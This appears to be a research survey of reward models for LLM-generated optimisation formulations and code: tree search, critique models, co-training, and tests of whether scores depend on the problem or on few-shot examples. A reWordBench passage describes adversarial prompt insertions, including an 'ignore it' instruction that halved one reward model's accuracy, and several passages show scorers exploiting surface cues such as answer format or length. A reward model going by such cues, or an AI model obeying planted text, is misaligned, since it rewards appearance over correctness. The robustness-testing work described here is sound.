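The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose it has tried a strategy for the workshop four times. Three attempts used a formulation with the ratio reversed and averaged 0.50. The fourth used another formulation and scored 0.40. The first formulation's rating is about 1.46 and the second's is about 2.06, so the search develops the second next, despite its lower score.

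Unlike reranking, the search can influence what the language model writes next. After a run of low scores, the search returns to the strategy and tries another reading of the problem, instead of repairing equations that follow from a bad reading. It still depends on the language model's ability to write a correct formulation.

But the trained reward model accounts for only a small part of the improvement. With a general language model as judge, the three-level search solved 123 of the 171 problems, eight fewer than with the trained reward model. Switching from reranking to the search while keeping the same reward model added 45 solved problems. The instructions for writing a strategy and listing implied requirements may help even without a good judge. Zhou and colleagues don't report a version with no judge, which would show how much the instructions help on their own.

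The short search may also limit how much a good judge can help. It runs for only 4 to 16 rounds, and the formula strongly favours new branches in the early rounds. In the workshop example, where scores run from 0 to 1, the first formulation would have needed an average score 0.70 higher than the second's to get the next attempt.

The full system found at least one correct program for 137 problems and selected a correct one for 131 of them. Zhou and colleagues see this small gap as evidence that the reward model selects reliably. The comparison overstates the reward model's reliability, because whenever the first program passes the gate, there is only one candidate to choose.

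The system still got 40 problems wrong. The mistake was in the formulation for 28 of them, in the strategy for nine and in the code for three. Fifteen of the 28 formulation errors were in the constraints, even though five of the ten kinds of mutation alter constraints.

### Returning a correction as well as a score

A written correction could help a language model produce a formulation it would otherwise miss. OR-PRM, Wang and colleagues' process reward model, checks four parts of a solution in order: the variables, the objective and constraints, the code, and the final output. It then rewrites the first part it marks as wrong.

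Wang and colleagues put much of their effort into cleaning the training data. They sampled 500 problems from each of four generated collections and found error rates ranging from at least 16% to at least 31%. The IndustryOR training set had the highest rate, and about 84% of its errors were modelling errors such as missing constraints. This set appears to be the OR-Instruct collection that SemOPT's reward model trained on, which also has 3,000 problems. Wang and colleagues kept only 1,375 of them.

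The filter had three checks. The program had to run, its plan had to satisfy the formulation's own constraints, and GPT-4o had to judge that the formulation matched the problem. Only the last check can detect a misreading of the problem, since candidate B's plan satisfies all of B's constraints. In one rejected example, three factories made three components and the aim was to assemble as many complete sets as possible. The formulation instead maximised the total number of components, which could produce many of one component and none of another.

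The filter left 8,656 problems, and when the team checked 100 of them by hand, about 96 were accurate. A tree search then produced over 550,000 steps with automatic labels. GPT-4o judged a sample of about 40,000 steps, and the team kept the roughly 20,000 on which its judgement matched the automatic label. In another hand check of 100 examples, 95 of the judgements were right.

One of the worked cases concerns a family with 7 million dollars to invest in up to four properties. If it buys property 4, it can't buy property 3. With x₃ and x₄ equal to 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, the three versions are:

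| Version | How it handles properties 3 and 4 | Annual income |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1 | 135,000 dollars |
| Runs but is wrong | x₄ ≤ x₃, so buying 4 requires buying 3 | 123,000 dollars |
| Doesn't run | correct formulation, but the code calls a function with too few arguments | none |

OR-PRM approved the first version. For the second, it explained the reversed condition and supplied the right one. For the third, it found the coding mistake and rewrote the code, but it also marked the constraints as incorrect, although the written formulation was right. So it didn't fully separate modelling errors from coding errors, even in a case chosen as an illustration. It also didn't have to predict the crash, because its input includes the program's output.

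Wang and colleagues don't report how often OR-PRM identifies each kind of program correctly, and they give no AUROC. The evidence comes from its effect on solving accuracy. These are averages over six cleaned benchmarks:

| Language model | Single solution | OR-PRM chooses among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.6% | 70.3% |
| LLMOPT, trained for optimisation | 73.6% | 80.5% |

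The gains are consistent, but the comparison with majority voting suggests they could come largely from avoiding failed programs. The first stage of training, which taught the model to imitate the critiques, raised the selection average on Mamo's two parts only from the base model's 41.0% to 43.0%. A second stage, which trained the model to prefer correct critiques over its own faulty ones, raised it to 51.0%.

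The test of corrections is more informative. A language model first wrote a formulation, OR-PRM criticised it, and the language model then wrote a program using both. On ComplexLP, the results were:

| Language model | One attempt, without critique | One attempt, with critique | Pass@8, without critique | Pass@8, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 59.5% |
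| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 43.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Better selection can't raise pass@8, so the critiques must have led to correct programs for problems on which all eight ordinary attempts had failed. The gain was about 40 problems for Qwen2.5-14B and seven for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's result is probably better evidence of what the critiques add. Qwen2.5-14B scored 3.6%, well below the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's 12.6%, so many of its failures may have come from bad code or formatting that was easy to repair. The team also doesn't compare OR-PRM's critiques with those of an untrained model, so a review by any competent model might have produced some of the gain.

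### Training the reward model and the generator together

SemOPT and OR-PRM train their reward models on a fixed collection of solutions. Such a collection can become out of date, because a language model makes different mistakes as it improves. StepORLM avoids this by alternating between training its reward model and training its generator, the language model that writes solutions. It started with 50,000 problems that GPT-4o had written and solved, trained Qwen3-8B on them, and then selected 13,000 problems that Qwen3-8B did not consistently answer correctly.

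Each of three rounds works as follows:

1. The generator writes four solutions to each of the 13,000 problems, and the solver runs them.
2. The reward model reads each whole solution, then marks every step correct or incorrect and explains why.
3. The generator trains on pairs of solutions. A solution with a correct result beats one without. If the results are equally good or bad, the one with the larger share of correct steps wins, and the pair counts for less when the difference is small.
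4. The reward model trains on those of its own critiques that agree with the solver.

In the last step, what the reward model learns depends on how the team defines agreement. If the solver returns a valid optimal solution, the team keeps critiques that approve every step. If the code fails or the problem is infeasible, it keeps critiques that find at least one mistake. Taken literally, this rule means candidate B is a success, so the team would keep a critique that approves the reversed ratio and discard one that finds the error. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues refer to a ground-truth label for each solution, so they may also compare the result with a reference answer.

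The reference solutions carry a similar risk. When GPT-4o produced several valid solutions to a training problem, the team kept the one with the best objective value. In the workshop example, they would have chosen B's 450 over A's 400.

In spite of this, training made the reward model better at choosing among solutions written by ORLM, which had no part in StepORLM's training rounds:

| Method | NL4Opt | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | Average of all seven test sets |
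|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver execution | 82.2% | 63.1% | 52.4% | 69.9% |
| Reward model before the three rounds | 87.3% | 55.0% | 47.6% | 68.7% |
| Reward model after the three rounds | 91.5% | 64.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% |

The average rose by 6.3 points. On the harder benchmarks, though, the trained reward model was only slightly better than solver execution, leading by two problems each on ComplexLP and IndustryOR. On NL4Opt, it was already 5 points ahead before the training. When StepORLM's own generator wrote the solutions, the trained reward model led by more on ComplexLP, 87.4% to 81.1%, or seven problems.

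The generator was also more accurate when the team kept training the reward model. Its average accuracy on single solutions was 81.4%, compared with 77.7% when the team froze the reward model at its starting point. On ComplexLP the difference was nearly 11 points.

Reading the whole solution before judging any step may help a reward model notice missing constraints. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the cheapest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. The formulation needs constraints that stop the route from splitting into separate loops. Qwen3 left these constraints out for a five-city problem in ComplexLP, and its program still returned the right cost, just as candidate C does for the workshop.

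In a related example, a solution used variables that required one constraint for each subset of cities, but its code left those constraints out. StepORLM's reward model flagged the omission. It also marked the choice of variables as incorrect, although that choice was mathematically sound, and recommended extra variables that make the constraints easier to code. This advice is useful for getting a working program, but the example shows that a mark of "incorrect" doesn't always indicate a wrong formulation.

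### Problem types absent from training

None of the three teams left a type of problem out of training to see whether the reward model could judge it. Zhou and colleagues verified that SemOPT's training problems don't appear in its benchmarks, but the benchmark problems could still be of the same types. They leave transfer to other domains for future work. OR-PRM trained on problems from the IndustryOR and ReSocratic collections and was tested partly on those collections' test sets. StepORLM's benchmarks come from outside its generated training data, but the team doesn't identify which problem types in the benchmarks, if any, were absent from training.

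There is better evidence that these reward models can judge solutions from other language models. StepORLM's reward model improved ORLM's results. When SIRL, a model trained for optimisation, generated the programs, SemOPT solved 66.7% of IndustryOR, compared with 45.2% for SIRL alone, and 85.6% of ComplexLP, compared with 80.2%. The search probably produced much of that gain.

A direct test would remove all routing problems, for example, from training and then measure AUROC within each one. The nearest evidence concerns models that write formulations rather than score them. *ProOPF* (2026) describes training a language model to build optimisation models for power grids. The hardest tasks change both the structure and the numbers of a standard model. Leaving these tasks out of training cut accuracy on them from 11.54% to 3.84% when the prompt included examples. Those percentages are consistent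 with three and one correct answers out of 26, so the drop may be a difference of only two problems.

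## Does the score depend on the problem in the prompt?

Candidate B is a good solution to a different problem, in which the workshop must make at least two tables for every chair. Its formulation and code agree, so a reward model can reject it only by comparing it with the problem in the prompt. A reader can find other mistakes, such as an arithmetic slip or a call to an undefined function, without seeing the problem. A reward model could therefore score well while making little use of the problem.

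### Removing the problem

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores for mathematics solutions depend on the problem. They scored solutions normally, then scored them again after removing the question, swapping it for another solution's question, or cutting half of the solution's steps. They used two Skywork process reward models and two reward models built on Llama 3.1, one that scores whole answers and one that scores steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the solutions for the Skywork models, and a weak 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated them for the other two.

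This table gives average accuracy over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math when each reward model chose among eight solutions:

| Reward model | Single solution | Own question | No question | Another question | First half of steps cut | Last half of steps cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole answer | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama, steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
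| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 64.3% |

Without the question, the two Llama reward models kept 71% and 77% of their gain over a single solution. The Skywork models had gained only about 2 points with the question, so their results give little evidence of whether the score depends on it. For the smaller Skywork model, removing the question changed the ranking of candidates less than replacing it with a different one or cutting the first half of the steps.

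Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that removing the question has minimal impact. The second claim is too strong. On GSM8K, the Llama model that scores whole answers fell from 74.7% to 68.6% without the question, a difference of about three and a half standard errors on 1,319 problems. On average, removing the question also lowered that model's performance as much as removing half of the solution did.

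The results for swapped questions, by contrast, suggest that the score does depend on the question. A reward model that ignored the question would rank the candidates the same way after the swap and keep its gain, but the Llama models lost their entire gain. This is roughly what should happen if a model compares each candidate with the question, since every candidate is wrong for the new question. It isn't proof, because a mismatched input could also make the scores erratic.

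The team also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, using the smaller Skywork model and solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This changed the scores more than removing or swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K. The team presents this as further evidence that the scores depend on consistency, but consistency with the question is part of being correct. If the workshop had 90 hours instead of 60, for example, candidate A's plan of 10 tables and 20 chairs would no longer be the best, and a good reward model should lower its score sharply. The test would be more informative if the team had reported how often the scores of correct solutions fell when the new numbers made them wrong.

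### What a small drop proves

A reward model can keep most of its accuracy without the question because solutions often restate the facts they use from it. Many wrong solutions also contain mistakes that can be found without the question, particularly when a weak language model wrote them.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong. In 80 pairs, the wrong solution contains an internal mistake. In the other 20, it correctly answers a misreading of the question. A reward model that never uses the question could get all of the first group right and half of the second, for a pairwise accuracy of 90%. A perfect reward model would score 100%, and would lose only 10 points if the question were removed. So a reward model can score 90% without comparing the solution with the question, and a small drop when the question is removed doesn't show that a model is unable to compare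 them.

The effect of removing the problem depends heavily on the mix of errors. Most wrong optimisation programs that run are like B and C, which look fine on their own. Removing the problem should therefore lower a good reward model's performance on them much more than it did in these mathematics tests. A small drop on such programs would probably be a bad sign, but Xu and colleagues didn't test any.

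### Rewording without changing the meaning

A second kind of test makes changes that should not affect the ranking. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench, an older benchmark, and tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs have an unfortunate regularity. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. The team swapped the two formats. For Python code, they tried three changes:

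- shortening variable names and removing unnecessary spaces in both programs
- adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one
- copying the wrong program below the correct one, and the correct one below the wrong one, where the added lines never run because the first program has already returned its result

| Reward model | Maths: original | Maths: formats swapped | Code: original | Code: shortened | Code: false comments | Code: other program added |
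|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 22% | 15% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 71% | 80% | 62% | 39% | 49% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 94% | 95% | 96% | 94% | 56% | 39% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 83% | 99% | 96% | 42% | 49% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | 84% | 79% | 98% | 96% | 63% | 81% |

The first three models return a number and the last two are generative. Part of the Skywork models' accuracy on mathematics evidently came from the format of the answer. Most models handled shortened code well, but false comments caused errors in all of them. The errors in the last column are more serious because both texts contain the same two programs in a different order. A model has to work out which lines run, and the smallest Skywork model chose the wrong text 85% of the time.

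These tests mostly change the candidate. Wu and colleagues also paraphrased prompts, but not for mathematics or code. Two of their other tests change only the prompt, and the reported results cover the whole benchmark, including chat and safety. In one, they shifted every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet and explained the cipher. Six of the seven models that return a number then scored between 60% and 68%, and the seventh scored 28%. The 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic fell only from 95% to 86%, presumably because it could decode more of the text.

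In the other test, the researchers put the better answer at the start of the prompt and added an instruction to ignore it. The accuracy of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which returns a number, fell from 87% to 44%. Extra text in the prompt can therefore affect how the model ranks answers, even when that text contains the better answer.

A reward model that ignores the prompt will pass every test that rewords only the prompt. Stability under rewording is therefore useful only if the model also changes its ranking of answers when the problem changes.

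There is some evidence that rewording an optimisation problem can affect whether language models formulate it correctly. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, rewrote 11 well-known constraint problems in new settings while trying to keep the mathematics the same. Claude 4 addressed the right problem in all 11 originals but in only eight of the rewritten versions. When a problem about a car factory was rewritten to be about a maker of knapsacks, all three language models tested replaced the separate demand for each type with one overall demand. Adding misleading sentences reduced the best result to five out of 11, although some of these sentences asked for something to be maximised, so the task could reasonably be read as optimisation. A reward model built on a similar language model may misread the same descriptions, but the study didn't test that.

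### Training a reward model to use the problem

Ordinary training on pairs does little to make a reward model use the prompt. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. One remedy is to add pairs in which the worse candidate answers a different question, as Zhu and colleagues did for CodeScaler. This teaches a model to reject off-topic programs, but it doesn't directly address candidate B, which is still about tables and chairs.

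Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, but it has the same difficulty. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer. If the reconstruction is poor, the answer probably has little to do with the prompt. They then added the reconstruction error to the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the reward model learns more from a pair when the preferred answer is also the more relevant one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

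The decoder was good at ignoring style. It preferred an original answer to a restyled version of the same answer 87.7% of the time, across mathematics, helpfulness and safety. But it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in the same test. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength, since it shows that the signal adds something different from human preferences. It is a serious limit for judging correctness, though. Anyone could reconstruct the workshop problem about as well from B as from A, so relevance can't distinguish them.

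*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method better suited to errors like B's. It puts a mistake into one step of a solution and recalculates the later steps from it. The training data mark the faulty step and everything after it as wrong. For the workshop problem, the method would reverse the ratio, correctly derive the plan of fifteen tables and no chairs, and mark that plan as wrong too. If the mistake is in a step that copies a fact from the problem, a reward model has to learn to check that step against the problem, because the steps don't contradict each other.

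Other methods try to make reward models less sensitive to presentation. *DynaCF* (2026) uses preferred answers, including mathematics and code, edited to change surface features but keep the main content. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On RewardBench's mathematics and code, its accuracy after the 28 changes that applied was 69.1%, compared with 65.9% for ordinary training, but it lost 1.7 points on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which worked less well in early experiments. Removing a bad cue may make a model depend more on the problem, or just on another cue.

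### When the prompt leaves out the problem

Training cannot make a reward model's score depend on the problem if the model never receives the problem. PARM's formulation scorer receives the problem and a candidate formulation, so it can compare them. In Fan and colleagues' algorithm, the code scorer receives the selected formulation and a candidate program, and its training pairs have the same form. Elsewhere, they say the code scorer's context comes from the formulation "and any accompanying prompt information", which could include the original problem. They leave the exact prompts to supplementary materials, so it remains unclear whether the code scorer receives the problem.

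Suppose the code scorer receives only the formulation, and the first stage has chosen B's. A program that faithfully implements t ≥ 2c looks correct, because the mistake was made in the first stage. The same formulation and program would be correct for a workshop that really needs two tables for every chair. The scorer receives the same text in both cases, so it must return the same score, even though the program is correct only for the second workshop.

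The training labels make this worse, because a program written from B's formulation passes only if a coding mistake cancels the reversed ratio. If one of 32 programs contains such a mistake, it can form up to 31 training pairs, and the unfaithful program is labelled better in every pair. For A's formulation, the labels favour faithful programs. A scorer that isn't given the problem can't distinguish these cases.

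Adding the original problem to the context would remove the contradiction, but it might not raise PARM's accuracy much, because all 32 programs come from one formulation and may share its error. It would help more in systems like SemOPT, which can write a new formulation when scores are low.

### A control with three prompts

Anyone with labelled candidates can check how much a reward model uses the problem by scoring each candidate with its own problem, with no problem, and with another problem of the same type. They can then calculate pairwise accuracy for each condition using the original pairs and labels, so the candidates don't have to be run again.

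For the second score, a fixed instruction such as "Solve the following problem" is probably better than an empty prompt, because a reward model's training may never have included one. Comments that restate the problem should be removed from the candidates first, or the input will still contain the problem.

The choice of the other problem affects what the third score can show. With a bakery problem, A and B are both wrong, so there is no right order for them. A near-twin of the original is more informative. If the new problem requires two tables for every chair, B becomes correct and A becomes wrong, so a reward model that uses the problem should reverse its ranking. On pairs like this one, where each candidate is right for one of the twins, two hypothetical reward models might score:

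| Reward model | Own problem | No problem | Twin problem, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each candidate with the problem | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the problem but prefers familiar constraints | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The contrast will be weaker on an ordinary set of pairs, because crashes and arithmetic mistakes lower a candidate's score under any prompt. Pairs in which both programs run are therefore worth reporting separately.

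The comparison should use pairwise accuracy instead of the scores themselves, because a new prompt can shift every candidate's score by the same amount. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes this for reward models trained on pairs. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) run a similar check on general helpfulness data, rescoring answers under a generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases. They measure how far scores fall under the wrong prompts, which shows whether the score depends on the prompt, but not whether that dependence helps tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their paraphrases would be a useful fourth condition, since accuracy should stay the same when only the wording changes.

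For a pipeline like PARM, the same control can test whether the scorer uses the original problem. An evaluator can score two programs, one faithful to A's formulation and one faithful to B's, first giving the scorer only each program's own formulation and then adding the original problem. If the scorer uses the problem, it should score A's program higher than B's much more often when the problem is included.

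## Do worked examples in the prompt make the scores more accurate?

PARM's reward models take worked examples as input, along with a candidate and its context. According to Fan and colleagues, the examples are specific to the task and show a reward model what to look for. In the bakery problem suggested earlier, the faulty formulation might leave out the oven's capacity.

The article doesn't say how many examples there are, whether any of them show mistakes, or whether the formulation and code stages use different ones. The examples may also have been meant for the generator rather than the reward models, since each reward model receives the generator's prompt together with the candidate.

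Fan and colleagues included worked examples in every run, so none of PARM's gains can be credited to the examples. They did vary the language models, the reward models, the training data and the number of candidates, and they switched off the repair loop and the formulation stage. The examples might add very little to the adapted reward models, which had already trained on tens of thousands of labelled programs, but might matter more to the unadapted ones.

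### Three ways for an example to act

A worked example in a generator's prompt changes the candidate solutions to be scored. If a judge writes out its assessment, an example in its prompt can show it which faults to look for and how to report them. For a reward model that returns one number, an example is only more text in the input, and the model has not been taught to learn from it if training never included such prompts.

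A rise in solving accuracy doesn't show whether a worked example improved the candidate solutions or the reward model's scores. If an example in the generator's prompt raises the share of correct candidates from 30% to 40%, the accuracy of choosing a candidate at random rises by 10 percentage points. Accuracy might rise just as much when the choice is made by a reward model that learned nothing from the example.

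*ConstraintLLM* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses examples only to improve the generator. The system writes programs for constraint programming, where a modeller states a problem using ready-made constraints such as AllDifferent (no two variables share a value) or Cumulative (tasks running at the same time can't use more than the available resource). To pick examples, a language model lists the types of constraint the new problem needs. The system then looks for solved problems with similar lists, measuring similarity as the number of types in both lists divided by the number in either. If a new problem needs AllDifferent, Cumulative and NoOverlap, a solved problem with only the first two has a similarity of 2/3. A factory scheduling problem can therefore serve as an example for a nurses' rota, even if their descriptions share few words.

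Solvers and test cases check the resulting programs without a reward model, so success there doesn't show whether examples make a reward model's scores more accurate. The same retrieval method could choose examples for a reward model, but it would miss the difference between candidates A and B, because they contain the same types of constraint and the list doesn't include the direction of the ratio.

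### Judges with eight examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) compares judges with and without examples, as a baseline for a method of its own. Two models with about 7 billion parameters, both able to read images, chose the better of two answers. They did this once with no examples and once with eight in the prompt. The text pairs below come from RewardBench's mathematics and code. The other pairs come from Multimodal RewardBench, where the question usually includes an image:

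| Judge | Pairs | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | mathematics and code, text | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | mathematics, with images | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | code, with images | 57.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mathematics and code, text | 70.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mathematics, with images | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | code, with images | 57.3% | 54.9% |

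With images, both judges got better at mathematics and worse at code, but these changes deserve little weight. The percentages are consistent with sets of 384 mathematics pairs and 452 code pairs, so Qwen judged about four more mathematics pairs correctly and about eleven fewer code pairs. Only LLaVA's drop in code is more than twice its standard error, and LLaVA was not far above chance to begin with. Its accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs also fell from 82.9% to 43.4%, so the examples seem to have disrupted its judging in general.

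The form of the examples may be the problem. In the code printed with the paper, the judge's instructions are to explain its reasoning and then give a verdict, but each example gives the verdict without any reasoning. A judge that imitates the examples will skip the reasoning. It also has to work out for itself what criteria decided the winning answer.

The team has another explanation for weak results in mathematics, which is that a few examples can define what counts as unsafe, but a few geometry problems are little help in judging number theory. If that is right, examples should help more in a narrower field such as optimisation modelling, where mistakes like missing or reversed constraints recur. None of these comparisons tested that prediction.

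### Giving examples to a reward model that returns a number

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two existing reward models, one of them a Skywork-Reward model, in four Indian languages with little training data: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English datasets on safety and helpfulness into these languages. The reward models did well in Hindi but were close to guessing in the other four. Without retraining the models, the team added examples to their input, each labelled positive or negative, from related languages with more data.

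The only part that RELIC trains is the retriever, the component that chooses the examples. For each answer with a known label, training works as follows:

1. Find the 25 good and 25 bad examples most similar to the answer, and form all 625 pairs of one good and one bad.
2. Put each pair in the reward model's prompt and score the answer.
3. If the answer is good, choose the pair that gave it the highest score. If it is bad, choose the pair that gave it the lowest.
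4. Train the retriever to rank that pair first for that answer.

The table gives pairwise accuracy with eight examples, averaged here over the four languages and two reward models:

| How the examples were chosen | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52.4% | 54.4% | 51.1% |
| At random | 51.8% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| By shared keywords | 54.9% | 58.4% | 52.9% |
| By similar meaning | 56.1% | 57.8% | 52.0% |
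| By a retriever trained for relevance | 58.6% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| By RELIC | 66.3% | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Random examples slightly lowered average accuracy on all three datasets. Similar examples usually helped, but on HH-RLHF in Santali, choosing them by meaning cut the Skywork model's accuracy from 61.0% to 54.7%. RELIC's gains over using no examples were far larger, at 11 to 14 points, and accuracy on HH-RLHF kept rising as the number of examples increased from one to eight.

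It's less clear that the reward models learned anything from the examples, because RELIC chooses a separate set for each answer. If both answers shared the same examples, any boost the examples gave to every answer would cancel out, but separate sets can boost one answer more than the other. Suppose a good answer scores 2.0 without examples and a bad one scores 2.5. If the good answer's examples would add 1 to any answer's score and the bad answer's examples add nothing, the good answer now scores higher, 3.0 to 2.5, even though the reward model is no better at telling the two apart.

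The training procedure encourages this by teaching the retriever to find examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones. The retriever can therefore learn to recognise good answers itself, in which case the reward model's scores would merely reflect the retriever's choice of examples. RELIC would still be useful, since it doesn't use the test labels, but a reward model given the same examples for every candidate might improve much less. Scoring both answers with the same eight examples would show whether this is so.

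The baseline without examples also has different instructions from the other prompts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the examples. And the task is very different from judging candidate B. These reward models could barely judge text in the target languages, so examples in a related, better-known language may have helped them with the language. That wouldn't help a reward model that understands the workshop problem but misses a reversed ratio.

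### Training a reward model to expect examples

The most relevant evidence for mathematics comes from a reward model trained with examples in its prompts. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes RetrievalPRM, a process reward model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and intended to better judge problems and solution styles that differ from its training data.

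For each step it scores, RetrievalPRM receives two kinds of reference. The first is a similar question with a full solution, each step marked plus for correct or minus for incorrect. In the printed example, the target question is how many seconds there are in 5.5 minutes. The reference question is the same but for 7.8 minutes, and its solution includes a step giving 7.8 × 60 as 46, which is marked minus. The second kind is individual steps that resemble the one being scored. These come only from solutions to similar questions, because similar-looking steps can have different meanings if, for example, p is a prime number in one question and a probability in another.

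The model then answers "plus" or "minus", and the score is the probability of "plus" relative to "minus". The instructions tell the model to rely on its own judgement if the references don't help.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested four versions on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step:

| References in training and testing | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
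|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and steps | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |

References raised the average by almost 6 points, with a gain on every set. Most of the gain came from the similar questions, while the similar steps helped mainly on the hardest problems. Using three similar questions did slightly worse than using fewer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt becomes too long or that the third question is less relevant.

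Each version was trained and tested with the same kind of prompt, so the 6 points measure the combined effect of training with references and using them in testing. They don't measure the effect of adding references to an ordinary process reward model, such as the ones PARM starts from.

It is also unclear whether RetrievalPRM would rank candidates better. Finding the first wrong step depends on a threshold, so a reward model can do better on this test just by becoming stricter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on the same human labels without references, accepted 86.3% of the correct solutions to Omni-MATH problems but found the first error in only 29.8% of the faulty ones. RetrievalPRM found the first error in 52.8% of the faulty solutions but accepted only 62.7% of the correct ones. If references only lowered every score by the same amount, best-of-N selection wouldn't change.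 An AUROC within each problem would show whether references also improve the ranking, but ProcessBench doesn't provide one.

### Adding examples without lengthening the prompt

The method that gives *Activation Reward Models* its name uses labelled examples without placing them in the final prompt. It works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another:

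1. Run the model on labelled examples and record what each attention head produces at the last word of the input.
2. Average these values over the examples.
3. Search for the set of heads whose averages are most useful for judging.
4. When a new answer arrives, put the averages in place of those heads' normal output, ask whether the answer meets the criteria, and take the probability of "Yes" as the score.

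Putting worked examples in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. On RewardBench's mathematics and code, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.6% as a judge without examples, 78.2% with 12 examples, and 78.9% with up to 130. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 130 examples gave 72.4%. Adding examples to the prompt raised LLaVA's score more, from 52.8% to 69.0%.

The gains mostly disappeared on the questions with images. Qwen rose from 57.0% to 59.6% in mathematics and from 57.3% to 60.2% in code. LLaVA stayed at about 53% in mathematics and fell from 57.9% to 50.6% in code. One possible reason is that a boxed answer marks every correct solution in RewardBench's mathematics, and a few labelled examples from the same benchmark are enough to reveal this. The team didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for any gain in code, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat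 the 78.9% as a measure of mathematical judgement.

Another of the team's tests shows how easily examples could teach a surface rule. In one part of the PreferenceHack benchmark, the better answer is a concise summary written by a person, and the worse one is a deliberately long and repetitive summary by GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen judge chose correctly 1.4% of the time without examples and 8.7% of the time with eight examples in the prompt. The new method, with 80 examples available, reached 78.4%. A model that learned only to prefer the shorter summary would do very well on this test. Applied to programs, the same rule would favour candidate C over A, because C is A without the storage limit and is therefore shorter.

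The evidence on how many examples to put in each prompt when recording the averages is unreliable. The team reports that more examples tended to help, but LLaVA's overall accuracy fell from 68.8% with two examples to about 65% with four or eight. Qwen's results with eight examples are identical to LLaVA's with four in all six columns, presumably because of a copying mistake.

These studies differ most in whether the scorer had a chance to learn what examples are for:

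| Scorer | Did its training include examples in the prompt? | What it receives when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| PARM's reward models | not stated | task-specific examples |
| LLaVA and Qwen as judges | not for this task | eight labelled pairs |
| Reward models used by RELIC | no, only the retriever was trained | eight labelled answers, chosen for each answer |
| RetrievalPRM | yes | similar questions and steps, with labels |
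| Activation reward models | no weights changed | averages from labelled examples |

### How examples can mislead

An example can lead a scorer to reward resemblance rather than correctness. Suppose the bakery in the prompt's example must bake at least two cakes for every loaf, so the correct formulation requires the first product to be at least twice the second. Candidate B has a constraint of this form, t ≥ 2c, and candidate A has it the other way round. A reward model that scores formulations by their similarity to the one marked "correct" will prefer B. Better retrieval doesn't remove this risk, because the closer the example is to the problem, the easier it is to overlook the detail that differs.

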